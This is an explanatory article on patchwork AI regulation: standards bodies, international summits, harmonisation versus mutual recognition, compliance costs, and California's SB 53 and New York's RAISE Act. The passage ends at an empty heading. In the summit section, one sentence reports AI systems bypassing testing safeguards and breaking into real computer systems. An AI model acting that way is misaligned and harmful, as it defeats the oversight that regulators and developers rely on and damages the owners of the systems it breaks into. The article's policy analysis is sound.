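# Patchwork AI rules, geopolitical rivalry and international cooperation on AI safety standards

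## Who makes AI rules and standards, and what "patchwork" means

Governments use laws, standards, codes and official tests to try to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No single authority regulates AI for the whole world. The European Union has one general law, the AI Act. The United States leaves most regulation to its states and to agencies that oversee particular industries, while China combines ethical guidelines with binding rules for specific technologies. A company that sells the same model in all these places answers to several authorities, and critics call the result a patchwork. The patchwork matters especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a few companies offer the same few models across much of the world.

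### Laws, codes, standards and tests

AI governance uses four kinds of instrument that are easy to confuse. Legislatures pass laws and agencies write regulations under them, and anyone who breaks either may face a penalty. A voluntary code lists commitments that companies may take on, such as the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2023. A technical standard is a written, agreed specification of how to build, test or manage something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. In a government evaluation, staff at an AI safety institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. These tests produce evidence but impose no obligations, and most such institutes have no power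 to regulate.

Voluntary instruments far outnumber laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites counts of more than 600 "soft law" programmes, such as codes, principles and certificates, and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. The study was written for a Montreal research centre with money from Google.org.

A single test can pass through several of these forms. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack, for example, starts as a research method. Evaluators build a mock company network, plant weaknesses in it, give the model a goal such as stealing a file, and record how far it gets without human help. Two teams may well get different results from the same model because one allows ten attempts and the other a hundred, or because only one supplies hacking tools. A standards committee can remove that difference by specifying the network, the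 tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. The committee's document is a technical standard, which developers are still free to ignore.

A legislature can then attach the standard to a legal duty, loosely or tightly. California chose a loose link in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, which requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and autonomous cyber-attack is one of the listed causes. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards, according to the bill digest on CalMatters, a news site. But an analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill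 prescribes no particular standard, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess these risks. A developer could therefore skip the standard cyber test, as long as it published an account of what it did instead.

The European link between standards and law is tighter. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a system that meets the official European standards also meets the Act's corresponding requirements. A company may prove compliance another way, but then it has to make the case itself. The tightest link is a law that names a standard and makes it compulsory, which is one form of incorporation by reference. Faveri and colleagues describe China's national AI standards as already mandatory.

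Law can also come before standards. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert discussion in which one speaker described a sequence that starts with public debate and moves to principles, then regulation, then standards that show how to carry out the regulation, and finally assurance, a check that a company has done what the standard requires. The EU works in this order, so companies have to wait for detail when the standards are late.

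### Who writes the standards, and why states compete over them

The best-known international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work jointly on AI and whose members are national standards bodies. The European Commission has asked two regional organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support the AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that is read well beyond the country. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. States compete over standards because a standard can determine who enters a market. Once a law refers to a standard, firms that already use similar methods comply,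 while their rivals have to rework theirs.

Competition over AI rules and standards is visible on all sides. Faveri and colleagues describe China's extensive participation in ISO/IEC work as a key part of its bid for international leadership in AI, and they found that by late 2025 geopolitical strain had reduced cooperation between the European bodies and ISO/IEC. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which some participants feared that the AI Act's standards would become the world's standards in practice, through a process that organisations outside the EU can hardly influence. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the American government has told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

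Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards used to measure their own systems. For example, private protocols such as the Model Context Protocol already determine how agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) call outside tools and what data they exchange with them. Software companies can change a protocol in weeks, while an ISO committee usually needs years for a standard.

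### One model in three markets

AI rules form a patchwork when several jurisdictions regulate the same AI system with rules that differ, overlap or conflict. Suppose a San Francisco company offers a new frontier model in California, France and Japan. California's SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework. In France, the company must deal with the AI Act, which applies in all 27 EU member states. Japan has a 2025 law whose title refers to promoting AI research and use. The company would face a patchwork if officials in each place wanted their own version of a cyber test of the model and their own report.

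How much a patchwork burdens developers depends on how its rules differ. *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (TechTarget, 2026) lists several overlapping efforts to ensure that AI systems can be shut down in an emergency, including a bill in the US House of Representatives, executive orders in California and Oregon, and "circuit breakers" in a Chinese governance framework. Bhagwat Swaroop, who runs the software company Sonatype, told TechTarget that a mix of state laws is manageable if the laws aim at the same outcomes, and that the expense comes from "conflicting technical measures". He expects developers to build once, to the strictest standard, as firms did when American states each passed a law on reporting data breaches. That works only where the strictest rule satisfies all the others, and it gives the strictest jurisdiction considerable influence over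 products sold elsewhere.

Governments can reduce the friction in several ways. One is harmonisation, which means making the rules the same. If California, the EU and Japan all adopted one text, the company would run one cyber test and file one report. The drawback is that everyone has to agree on the text. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise warned that standards could drift toward the weakest version everyone would accept, and wanted individual jurisdictions to have room to set higher ones.

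Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction keeps its own rules but accepts tests or approvals completed under the other's. Japanese officials might accept a cyber test that a French laboratory ran under EU procedures, even if Japan would have designed the test differently. They would need good reason to trust the laboratory, so mutual recognition depends on shared definitions and a way to check the testers.

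Interoperability is a looser arrangement in which the rules still differ but are compatible enough for one set of evidence to serve several regulators. The company runs the cyber test once and sends the same results to regulators in Sacramento, Brussels and Tokyo, who may reach different decisions about them. Faveri and colleagues compare this to the standard shipping container. Countries have different rules on speed limits, drivers' rest hours and even which side of the road to drive on, but the same container can travel through all of them because they all accept its size. They concede that AI is less simple than freight. That is a large concession, because methods for testing frontier models keep changing, whereas a container's dimensions are settled.

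People in the field use these terms loosely. Faveri and colleagues use "harmonisation" and "interoperability" to mean much the same thing. An anonymous participant quoted by Tanner and colleagues wanted to keep "interoperability" for technical systems that exchange information and use "compatibility" for laws, arguing that mixing the two can make a contested policy choice look like a technical necessity. The distinction matters in practice because a government can accept another country's test results without giving up any say over what those results should lead to.

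The company can use regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest or most convenient rules. If California required an expensive cyber test before training could continue, the company might train its next model elsewhere. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares the practice to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. Marwala names no developer that has moved for this reason. Moving works against rules that apply where a company builds a model, but much less well against rules that apply where it sells the model. To escape the AI Act entirely, the company would have to give up its French customers.

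### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Political leaders have discussed AI at international summits since 2023. According to TIME (2026), the summits' original purpose was to coordinate global action against threats from advanced AI. The first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was a closed event about risk. Several countries founded AI safety institutes in the months around it. The Seoul summit of May 2024 also focused on risk.

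The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris named it the AI Action Summit and shifted most of the attention from safety to investment and adoption. US Vice President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom joined the 62 signatories of the closing statement. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus attributes much of this shift, but not all of it, to the Trump administration. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that compliance costs could kill the company.

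New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. Brookings, in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), put attendance at 300,000 and judged the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The closing declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), contained no concrete commitments. That probably explains why 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it by the time it was released. The countries included China, every G7 member and, unlike in Paris, the United States. Brookings took the American signature as a hint that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while refusing binding international rules.

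Safety remained part of the agenda. A writer for IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, heard so much about global cooperation and shared tools in New Delhi that it seemed almost a return to Bletchley Park. In September 2026, after AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, count 20 governments and the European Union as supporters. The list as first published included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States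 or China, where the leading developers are based. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Three positions

One of three positions in this debate is that fragmented rules harm both innovation and security. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* that incoherent rules make it more expensive to offer AI systems across borders and hurt small firms most, because they cannot afford the lawyers that large firms can. The security argument is that gaps between jurisdictions let dangerous models escape testing and keep warnings from reaching the governments that need them.

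A second position is that allied states should agree on common standards and test methods and share what they learn about incidents. Its supporters argue that countries that already trust one another can move faster than the whole United Nations, and that if these allies don't write the standards, a rival or the companies will.

People who hold the third view prefer variety or national control, for different reasons. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, favour many linked institutions over one central body because they think only a distributed network can keep up with AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, objects to central control in principle and told the New Delhi summit that AI governance "must be local" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).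 Other critics suspect that any common standard would mostly suit the strongest country involved in setting it.

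## What conflicting rules cost in money and security

Critics of the patchwork argue that when governments write different rules for the same goal, developers must pay to comply in each jurisdiction before they earn anything there, which is hardest on small firms. Some companies then launch late or stay away, they say, so people in those countries get fewer products, and the firms that can afford to operate everywhere face less competition. They also argue that differing rules harm security, because civil regulation raises costs for companies that also supply armed forces, allies end up with systems they cannot share, careless developers use the gaps between jurisdictions, and rivals pull ahead. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, warned of a "patchwork of incompatible rules that increase compliance costs and weaken governance".

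The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have compared the texts of AI rules directly. Economists and business groups have estimated the cost of differing rules in banking, international trade and American federal regulation, but applying those estimates to AI is an extrapolation.

### How far AI rules differ

Fritz and Giardini run Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation around the world. In a study the project published (Digital Policy Alert, 2024), they went through eleven AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph, coded 70 regulatory requirements, and matched each one to one of the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The principles are broad aims such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and 47 governments had endorsed them. The comparison therefore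 shows how governments turn aims that many of them share into specific requirements.

China devotes more than 30% of its AI requirements to fairness, while the EU devotes 15% to fairness and more than 40% to accountability. Under fairness, both require non-discrimination and data protection, but China also requires content moderation and the EU requires human oversight. Their non-discrimination duties differ too. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and forbid providers of recommendation algorithms from discriminating on price. The EU bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data and to keep monitoring for discrimination.

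The duties in Fritz and Giardini's example differ a great deal but contradict each other little. A company could obey all of them at once, because none forbids what another requires. Meeting them all is expensive, though, and Chinese content moderation might well require a separate version of the product. Rules would truly conflict if one country told developers to keep users' conversations for five years so that investigators could examine them, and another told developers to delete them after 30 days, because no single product could satisfy both.

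Differing rules can also confuse the public. Governments often require developers to disclose AI use only in particular settings, such as deepfakes or high-risk systems, and each government chooses its own. Fritz and Giardini worry that people will get used to seeing labels and then assume that no AI was involved when a label is missing. Someone who follows news and video from several countries is unlikely to know which rule applied to each item.

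The project also keeps a running record of new AI rules, and Fritz and Giardini counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. Such totals indicate how much a legal team has to read, but they are a poor measure of conflict, because many laws repeat or carry out other laws. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the EU's AI Act, so they mostly put one shared law into effect. Schrepel adds that uneven enforcement now strains the EU's single market more than differing national rules do. If so, agreeing on a common text is only part of the work, since each of the 27 administrations can still interpret and enforce it differently.

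### A worked example of compliance costs

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety test costs about the same whether the model goes on to earn $1 million or $1 billion. The following example uses invented figures to compare the effect on a large and a small developer.

Suppose each market requires a test and a technical file that together cost $1.5 million, plus $0.5 million of local work such as legal advice, translation and filing. A large developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and a small one has $50 million. Without mutual recognition, each regulator requires its own test and file. With mutual recognition, every regulator accepts the test and file prepared for the first market, so the developer pays only for local work in each additional one.

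| Number of regimes | Cost without mutual recognition | Share of revenue (large firm / small firm) | Cost with mutual recognition | Share of revenue (large firm / small firm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | 0.02% / 4% | $2 million | 0.02% / 4% |
| 3 | $6 million | 0.06% / 12% | $3 million | 0.03% / 6% |
| 10 | $20 million | 0.2% / 40% | $6.5 million | 0.065% / 13% |

*Hypothetical figures.*

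The large developer could easily absorb the cost of ten regimes, but the small one could not survive it without mutual recognition and would struggle even with it. In practice the small developer would never pay the $20 million, because it would decide market by market. Suppose an eleventh country would bring it $1.2 million in profit before compliance costs. If that country requires its own test, the small developer would have to spend $2 million to earn $1.2 million, so it stays out. If the country accepts the existing test, the developer spends only $0.5 million and enters. The large developer expects $100 million from the same country, so it enters either way. Under this sort of patchwork, small countries would lose their small suppliers first, and the large suppliers would face less competition there.

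Mutual recognition does not resolve contradictory rules. If two of the ten regimes demanded incompatible designs, the developer would still have to pay for a second version of the product. If that version cost $5 million, the total bill would rise to $25 million without recognition and $11.5 million with it.

The example makes the patchwork argument look stronger than it is in one respect, because it assumes that every firm has the same duties. Legislators can exempt small firms, and some do. California's SB 53, for instance, applies its publication duty only to large developers. Under rules of that kind, a small firm's cost could be close to zero. Faveri and colleagues complain that fragmentation favours firms rich enough to build different systems for different legal environments. Their complaint fits best where a law regulates uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and applies to companies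 of any size.

### Delay and withdrawal

A company can also respond to a costly rule by delaying release in the country that imposes it. Suppose a developer replaces its best model every six months and one country's regulator takes four months to examine each new one. Customers in that country would have the current model for two months out of every six and the previous model for the other four. A four-month delay would hardly matter for a product that changes slowly, such as a lift or a boiler.

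Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the company's choice as a game played in turns. The government first decides whether to regulate, and the company then complies or evades. If it evades, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company may leave the market at any stage if it decides that staying is not worthwhile. It is most likely to comply when evasion would cost more than compliance, or when it expects misbehavior to bring harsher rules.

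Companies have left markets and delayed launches, which Fritz and Giardini take as early signs of a fragmenting market. Their examples, from around 2024, include Meta's delay in bringing AI tools to the EU, OpenAI's exit from China, Apple's removal of generative AI apps from its Chinese app store, and Apple's decision at the time to keep its own AI out of Europe. By their own account, however, Apple's decision on Europe resulted from antitrust rules. The other cases could all be reactions to one demanding regime rather than to the burden of many differing ones. Lancieri and colleagues recall that Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, so harmonisation on Chinese terms would not have helped them.

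In speeches, politicians tend to conflate "too many different rules" with "too many rules". Fritz and Giardini explicitly object to regulation without coordination, and say they do not think AI regulation as such stifles innovation. The best evidence for their view would be a company that could manage any one of the regimes but gave up because of their combined burden, like the small developer in the example above. A large company's exit from a single strict market is much weaker evidence.

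### Measured costs in other fields

The most detailed estimate concerns American companies and the federal agencies that oversee them. In the *Journal of Finance*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, asked what happens to a company when several agencies regulate the same subject. They used the Federal Register, the government's daily record of its rules, proposals and notices, from 1994 to 2019, and had software sort the text into 100 topics. For each topic and year they worked out what share of the words each agency had written, and calculated

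fragmentation = 1 − (sum of the squared shares).

If one agency wrote everything on a topic, its share is 1 and the score is 0. If two agencies wrote half each, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The score approaches 1 as more agencies share a topic. Nuclear materials scored below 0.4 and freedom of information about 0.95. The researchers then measured how much of each company's annual report dealt with each topic, and used those proportions to calculate a weighted average of the topic scores for that company and year.

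Having several regulators could help a company, which might follow the most lenient one or concentrate on the one it could best influence. It could also hurt the company, which would have to satisfy them all and could not foresee what they would do. The results in the working paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), fit the second prediction. A rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much values vary) in a company's score went with a rise in overheads of 3.8% of a standard deviation. It also went with falls of 3.2% of a standard deviation in productivity and 4.7 to 5.0% of a standard deviation in return on assets. The paper's figures imply extra overheads of about $1 a year for every $100 of assets, which would hurt a company with thin margins but would hardly threaten a rich one. A popular summary, LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, omits the words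 "of a standard deviation" when it gives the fall in return on assets, which makes the effect look far larger.

The effects on competition are more striking. The same rise was associated with a company having about six fewer close competitors in its line of business; the median company had 26. In the published version, the researchers add that small firms became more likely to exit, as we would expect from the compliance-cost example.

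Kalmenovitz and colleagues also tried to separate the burden of repetition from that of inconsistency. Agencies sometimes write documents jointly, which makes contradictions unlikely. For companies whose business fell mostly under jointly written topics, the effect of fragmentation on overheads was about a fifth smaller (a coefficient of 0.432 against 0.545). The researchers conclude that inconsistency does more harm than repetition. A reduction of one fifth seems modest support for that conclusion, and it suggests that writing rules jointly removes only part of the cost to companies.

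It is hard to say how far these findings apply to AI. The sample included only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out young start-ups. The agencies all belonged to one government, whose president and courts could settle disputes between them. Separate national governments have no such shared authority, which could make their conflicts worse. On the other hand, a company can leave a foreign market far more easily than it can leave its home government's jurisdiction. The researchers compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year, which rules out many other explanations. They also looked for sudden, large changes in fragmentation, which would have given stronger evidence of cause and effect, but found no suitable ones. They measured costs to companies, but not what the public gained from oversight by more than one agency.

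CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes another econometric study with similar results. Companies under highly fragmented regulation had higher overheads and more volatile income, and financial analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. The researchers argue that a buyer who cannot put a price on this uncertainty is more likely to walk away. Many AI start-ups hope to be bought by a larger company, so the same uncertainty could in principle prevent a sale, though this is an extrapolation.

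The largest cost estimate in the debate comes from finance. IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) reports a survey of more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at major financial institutions, which put the cost of diverging national rules at 5 to 10% of annual turnover, or more than $780 billion a year worldwide. Institutions with turnover below $100 million were twice as likely as larger ones to report very material costs. Just over half of respondents said the cost had drawn resources away from risk management. This is probably the most relevant result for AI safety, since a developer's compliance staff and safety researchers may compete for the same budget.

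The figure needs careful handling because it comes from the opinions of people who deal with regulators for a living, and nobody checked it against company accounts. The survey's sponsors, a federation of accountancy bodies and a business lobby, both wanted rules to be more closely aligned. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents banks, still cited the figure seven years later in *The costs of fragmentation and possible solutions* (2025).

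Trade economists infer the cost of differing rules from how much countries sell to each other. The OECD's *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)* compared service regulations in pairs of countries and scored each pair by the weighted share of measures on which their rules differed, from 0 (identical rules) to 1 (different rules on every measure). The average score was 0.26. A score 0.05 lower was associated with 2.5% higher services exports on average. Where markets were otherwise open, the average difference of 0.26 was equivalent to a tariff of between 20% and 75%.

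That range is wide enough that the estimates should be treated with caution. They cover services such as telecommunications, law and engineering in the years around 2015, and some of the effect may run from trade to rules, because countries that already trade heavily have more reason to align their rules. According to CFI.co's *OECD* (2016), an article on these estimates, highly specialised services gain most from regulatory cooperation because their customers care more about finding the supplier that suits them best. A hospital that needs a model for reading rare scans is closer to that kind of customer than someone who wants any competent chatbot. Regulatory differences also hurt trade most between countries with few other barriers, which suggests that allies with few such barriers would gain most from common standards.

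According to an OECD paper (2019), non-tariff measures cost most economies two to ten times as much as tariffs. These measures include every rule that affects trade, and a rule can be expensive even when every country has the same one. The paper attributes the avoidable part of the cost to countries applying different standards and methods to reach similar objectives. *Lowering Regulatory Trade Costs* (Pelkmans, 2023) therefore considers global technical standards, trade agreements and cooperation between regulators as ways to reduce the cost.

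Together, the studies make it likely that differing AI rules cost money and burden small firms more than large ones, but they don't support a dollar figure. Multiplying AI revenue by IFAC's 5 to 10%, or treating the OECD's tariff equivalents as a tax on AI models, would be guesswork.

### Suppliers of armed forces, allies and rivals

The widest-ranging civil AI regulations, including the AI Act, exempt military uses. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, which surveys the law as of early 2025, argues that these regulations still affect defence because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system serves civilian and military customers.

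Suppose a company sells image-recognition software to farmers for surveying crops and to armies for reconnaissance. If civil rules make the farming version unprofitable in Europe, the company may drop the product there altogether, and European armies would lose a supplier even though no military rule applied to it. If the company stays, it has to document its training data for the civil regulator, and it will probably pass part of that expense on to military buyers. A court could also interpret a civil surveillance law in a way that makes it harder for the defence ministry to justify using the software. An Atlantic Council paper warns of all three effects, which it describes as effects on the tools available to defence, on its costs and risks, and on its "license to operate".

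They present these as possibilities that defence officials should watch for, which fairly describes the evidence. A demanding civil rule that was identical in every country would also cause most of the damage. Differences between countries' rules make it worse only if the company has to split its engineers between several civil versions, or if one country's rule shuts it out of a market it needed to cover its costs.

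Conflicting rules could also make it harder for allied forces to share software. Two air forces that operate together might want to use the same program to predict engine failures. If one country requires the developer to keep the maintenance records that trained the program, while the other limits how long anyone may hold them, crews from the two countries might have to run different programs on the same type of aircraft. Harmonising civil law would remove only part of the problem, because defence organisations also write their own rules. According to an Atlantic Council paper, the American national security community has separate frameworks for its different components. Allies would still have to reconcile rules like these, on top of their usual restrictions on secret information and exports.

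The complaint that patchwork rules are expensive is in tension with the complaint that they leave gaps, because one rule cannot have both effects on the same developer. A developer that must satisfy ten regulators pays a lot, but all ten examine its model, while a developer that can choose the most lenient regulator pays little and may escape scrutiny. Both complaints can still be right if the expense comes from rules on selling a model, which add up, and the gaps come from rules on building it, which a company can escape by moving.

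Lancieri and colleagues describe how governments can encourage such moves. They read President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several of the Biden administration's AI safety measures, as a signal to companies that America is a more permissive place to operate. Other governments then find it harder to stay strict, because they risk losing investment as well as companies. Common minimum rules would help limit that kind of competition, but they would do less about the evasion that Lancieri and colleagues expect where a government lacks the technical skill or political will to enforce its own law. Illegal products would stay on sale there alongside legal ones, even if a treaty changed the wording of the law.

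The last step in the security argument, that democracies with a patchwork of rules will fall behind a rival with a single set, usually China, has the least support. In the example above, ten regimes cost the large developer an invented 0.2% of its revenue, and a real figure would have to be many times higher to slow a leading laboratory's research. Chinese developers have binding rules at home, and if they sell abroad they face the same foreign patchwork as everyone else. A better version of the argument concerns scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect that if rules differ so much that companies have to build a separate model for each jurisdiction, companies will lose the economies of scale that have made AI development efficient. That danger comes from governments that insist on control over data, computing and models for strategic reasons, and Lancieri and colleagues think some will knowingly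 accept the loss of efficiency.

Closer alignment among allies could deepen the division with China. Faveri and colleagues warn that American tariffs and export controls may push China into technological isolation and speed up the growth of competing AI ecosystems. An allied standard that seemed designed to exclude Chinese firms might have a similar effect.

### The case for letting rules differ

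The OECD's *International regulatory co-operation and trade* separates the costs of regulatory differences that reflect a country's own conditions and preferences from the costs of those that arise because officials wrote their rules in isolation. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which two agencies want the same pollution data, one in metric units and the other in imperial. The choice of units doesn't reflect a difference in values, and a common format would save money without harming the environment. By contrast, a government that gave up a ban on social scoring to match a neighbour would save companies some trouble but deprive its citizens of a protection they may have wanted.

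Lancieri and colleagues describe a world of "benign fragmentation", in which countries keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage and evasion but still let companies work across borders. They think this can function well if compliance costs are modest and economies of scale do not matter much. The second condition is hard to meet for frontier models, which cost so much to develop that companies want to sell the same one everywhere. It is easier to meet for the smaller systems that companies build on top of those models, such as a tool for sorting job applications, which already needs some adaptation to local employment law. The case for local rules is therefore stronger for uses of AI than for the testing of frontier models.

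Variety in AI rules also lets governments learn from one another. Nobody yet knows which rules work, and a country that adopts a common text early may be adopting a mistake. Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma for rule-makers. Copying existing rules keeps the overall system simple but entrenches their flaws, while writing new ones may improve on the old but makes the system more complicated. Fritz and Giardini criticize the patchwork but recommend borrowing from several of its pieces. They suggest that a government that wants to give people a right to information about AI systems could take the list of what to disclose from Brazil, the procedure for requesting it from South Korea and the exceptions from the EU. That government would have less to choose from if all three had started from one international text.

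Governments learn little from policy experiments, however, unless somebody compares the results, which requires at least some common definitions. If three countries set different thresholds for reporting an AI failure and also count failures differently, nobody can tell from their figures which threshold was best.

Critics of harmonisation fear most of all that countries will agree on too little. If every member has to approve a text, the most reluctant one can hold out until the text suits it, and governments that wanted more may find it hard to justify going further alone. Lancieri and colleagues point out that businesses often support harmonisation because it cuts their costs. They describe a harmonised regime that companies have shaped for their own benefit as "the real and ultimate risk". They cite privacy law as a precedent, arguing that technology companies blocked enforcement of Europe's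 data protection rules by capturing the Irish regulator.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found evidence for this fear, although they were studying something else. Companies spent less on lobbying when regulation of their business became more fragmented. The researchers' explanation is that money buys less influence when several agencies share a subject and nobody can tell which one will matter. This is another inconvenience for companies, but it gives citizens who worry about regulatory capture a reason to keep several regulators.

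A single strict jurisdiction can also raise standards elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. They doubt that the AI Act will have the same reach, partly because companies have been willing to withhold products from Europe. But standards can rise this way only while one jurisdiction is free to be stricter than the rest.

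Variety also protects against shared mistakes. GFMA, which wants less fragmentation, repeats the view that national differences in financial regulation can act as firewalls that keep stress from spreading across borders. Separate AI tests work in a similar way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good laboratory misses a dangerous flaw in a model one time in five. If every country relies on that laboratory, the flaw gets through everywhere 20% of the time. If two laboratories work independently, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and three miss it 0.8% of the time. In the earlier example, mutual recognition cut the cost of ten regimes from $20 million to $6.5 million by replacing ten tests with one, which also removes the protection that independent tests provide.

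Governments could keep much of the savings from shared testing and much of the protection from repeated testing. If the ten regimes agreed to accept any two independent tests, the developer would pay $3 million for testing and $5 million for local work. The $8 million total is less than half the cost of ten separate regimes, and the chance of missing a flaw would be 4%, compared with 20% for a single test. A third test would raise the total to $9.5 million.

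The arithmetic works only if the laboratories are independent. Two teams will tend to miss the same flaws if they use the same method or if both rely on the developer for information. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, thinks that too few public institutions can test frontier AI on their own, and that governments may come to depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need. Komaitis would build up expertise in many places and connect it, as the internet's founders did when they left technical standards to one organisation and the allocation of network addresses to regional ones. The comparison supports having many institutions but offers less support for having many standards, since the internet's networks rely on shared protocols to exchange data.

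## American state laws and the attempt to replace them with one federal rule

The United States is a test of the patchwork argument within a single country, because its states can regulate AI developers unless Congress passes a law that overrides theirs (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that states could create a compliance patchwork if they took dramatically different approaches to frontier models. New York's legislature had just passed a bill that would bar the release of models posing certain risks, and a Michigan bill would have made developers submit to outside audits. California's SB 53, which became law that September, contained neither provision. Within a year New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's, and Illinois had enacted a third version.

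### What California and New York require of developers

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both count a model as frontier if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains such a model has a few light duties, but most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The definitions match almost word for word in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, which reproduces the California text, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form.

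The main duty in both states is to publish a framework on catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, security against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Developers decide most of the content but must do what they have written. If a framework promises a cyber-attack test before every release, a developer that skips the test breaks the law, even though neither state requires the test itself. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely, since a developer that promised only to "consider" testing could skip it legally.

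Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model that gives its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Both states accept a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, so one document can meet this requirement under both laws.

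| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Extra work in New York for a company that complies in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Possibly a more detailed document |
| Report on each new model | System card accepted | Same contents, system card accepted | None |
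| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office agrees to | A second submission |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | A new filing and a fee |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No provision | None |
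| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Greater exposure |
| Future changes | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature | The office can write rules and consider further reporting duties | Unknown |

The states also set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but neither law forbids anything the other requires. A company can publish one framework written to New York's level of detail, and the remaining work is paperwork. New York's fee should be bearable too. If its office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally (invented figures), each would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large. The penalties are also modest relative to revenue.

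Each law lets the state accept a federal incident rule in place of its own, but neither has a similar clause for another state's rule. The two laws are similar now, but no institution is responsible for keeping them that way. New York's office could make them differ again by adding its own reporting duties.

### How the state laws converged

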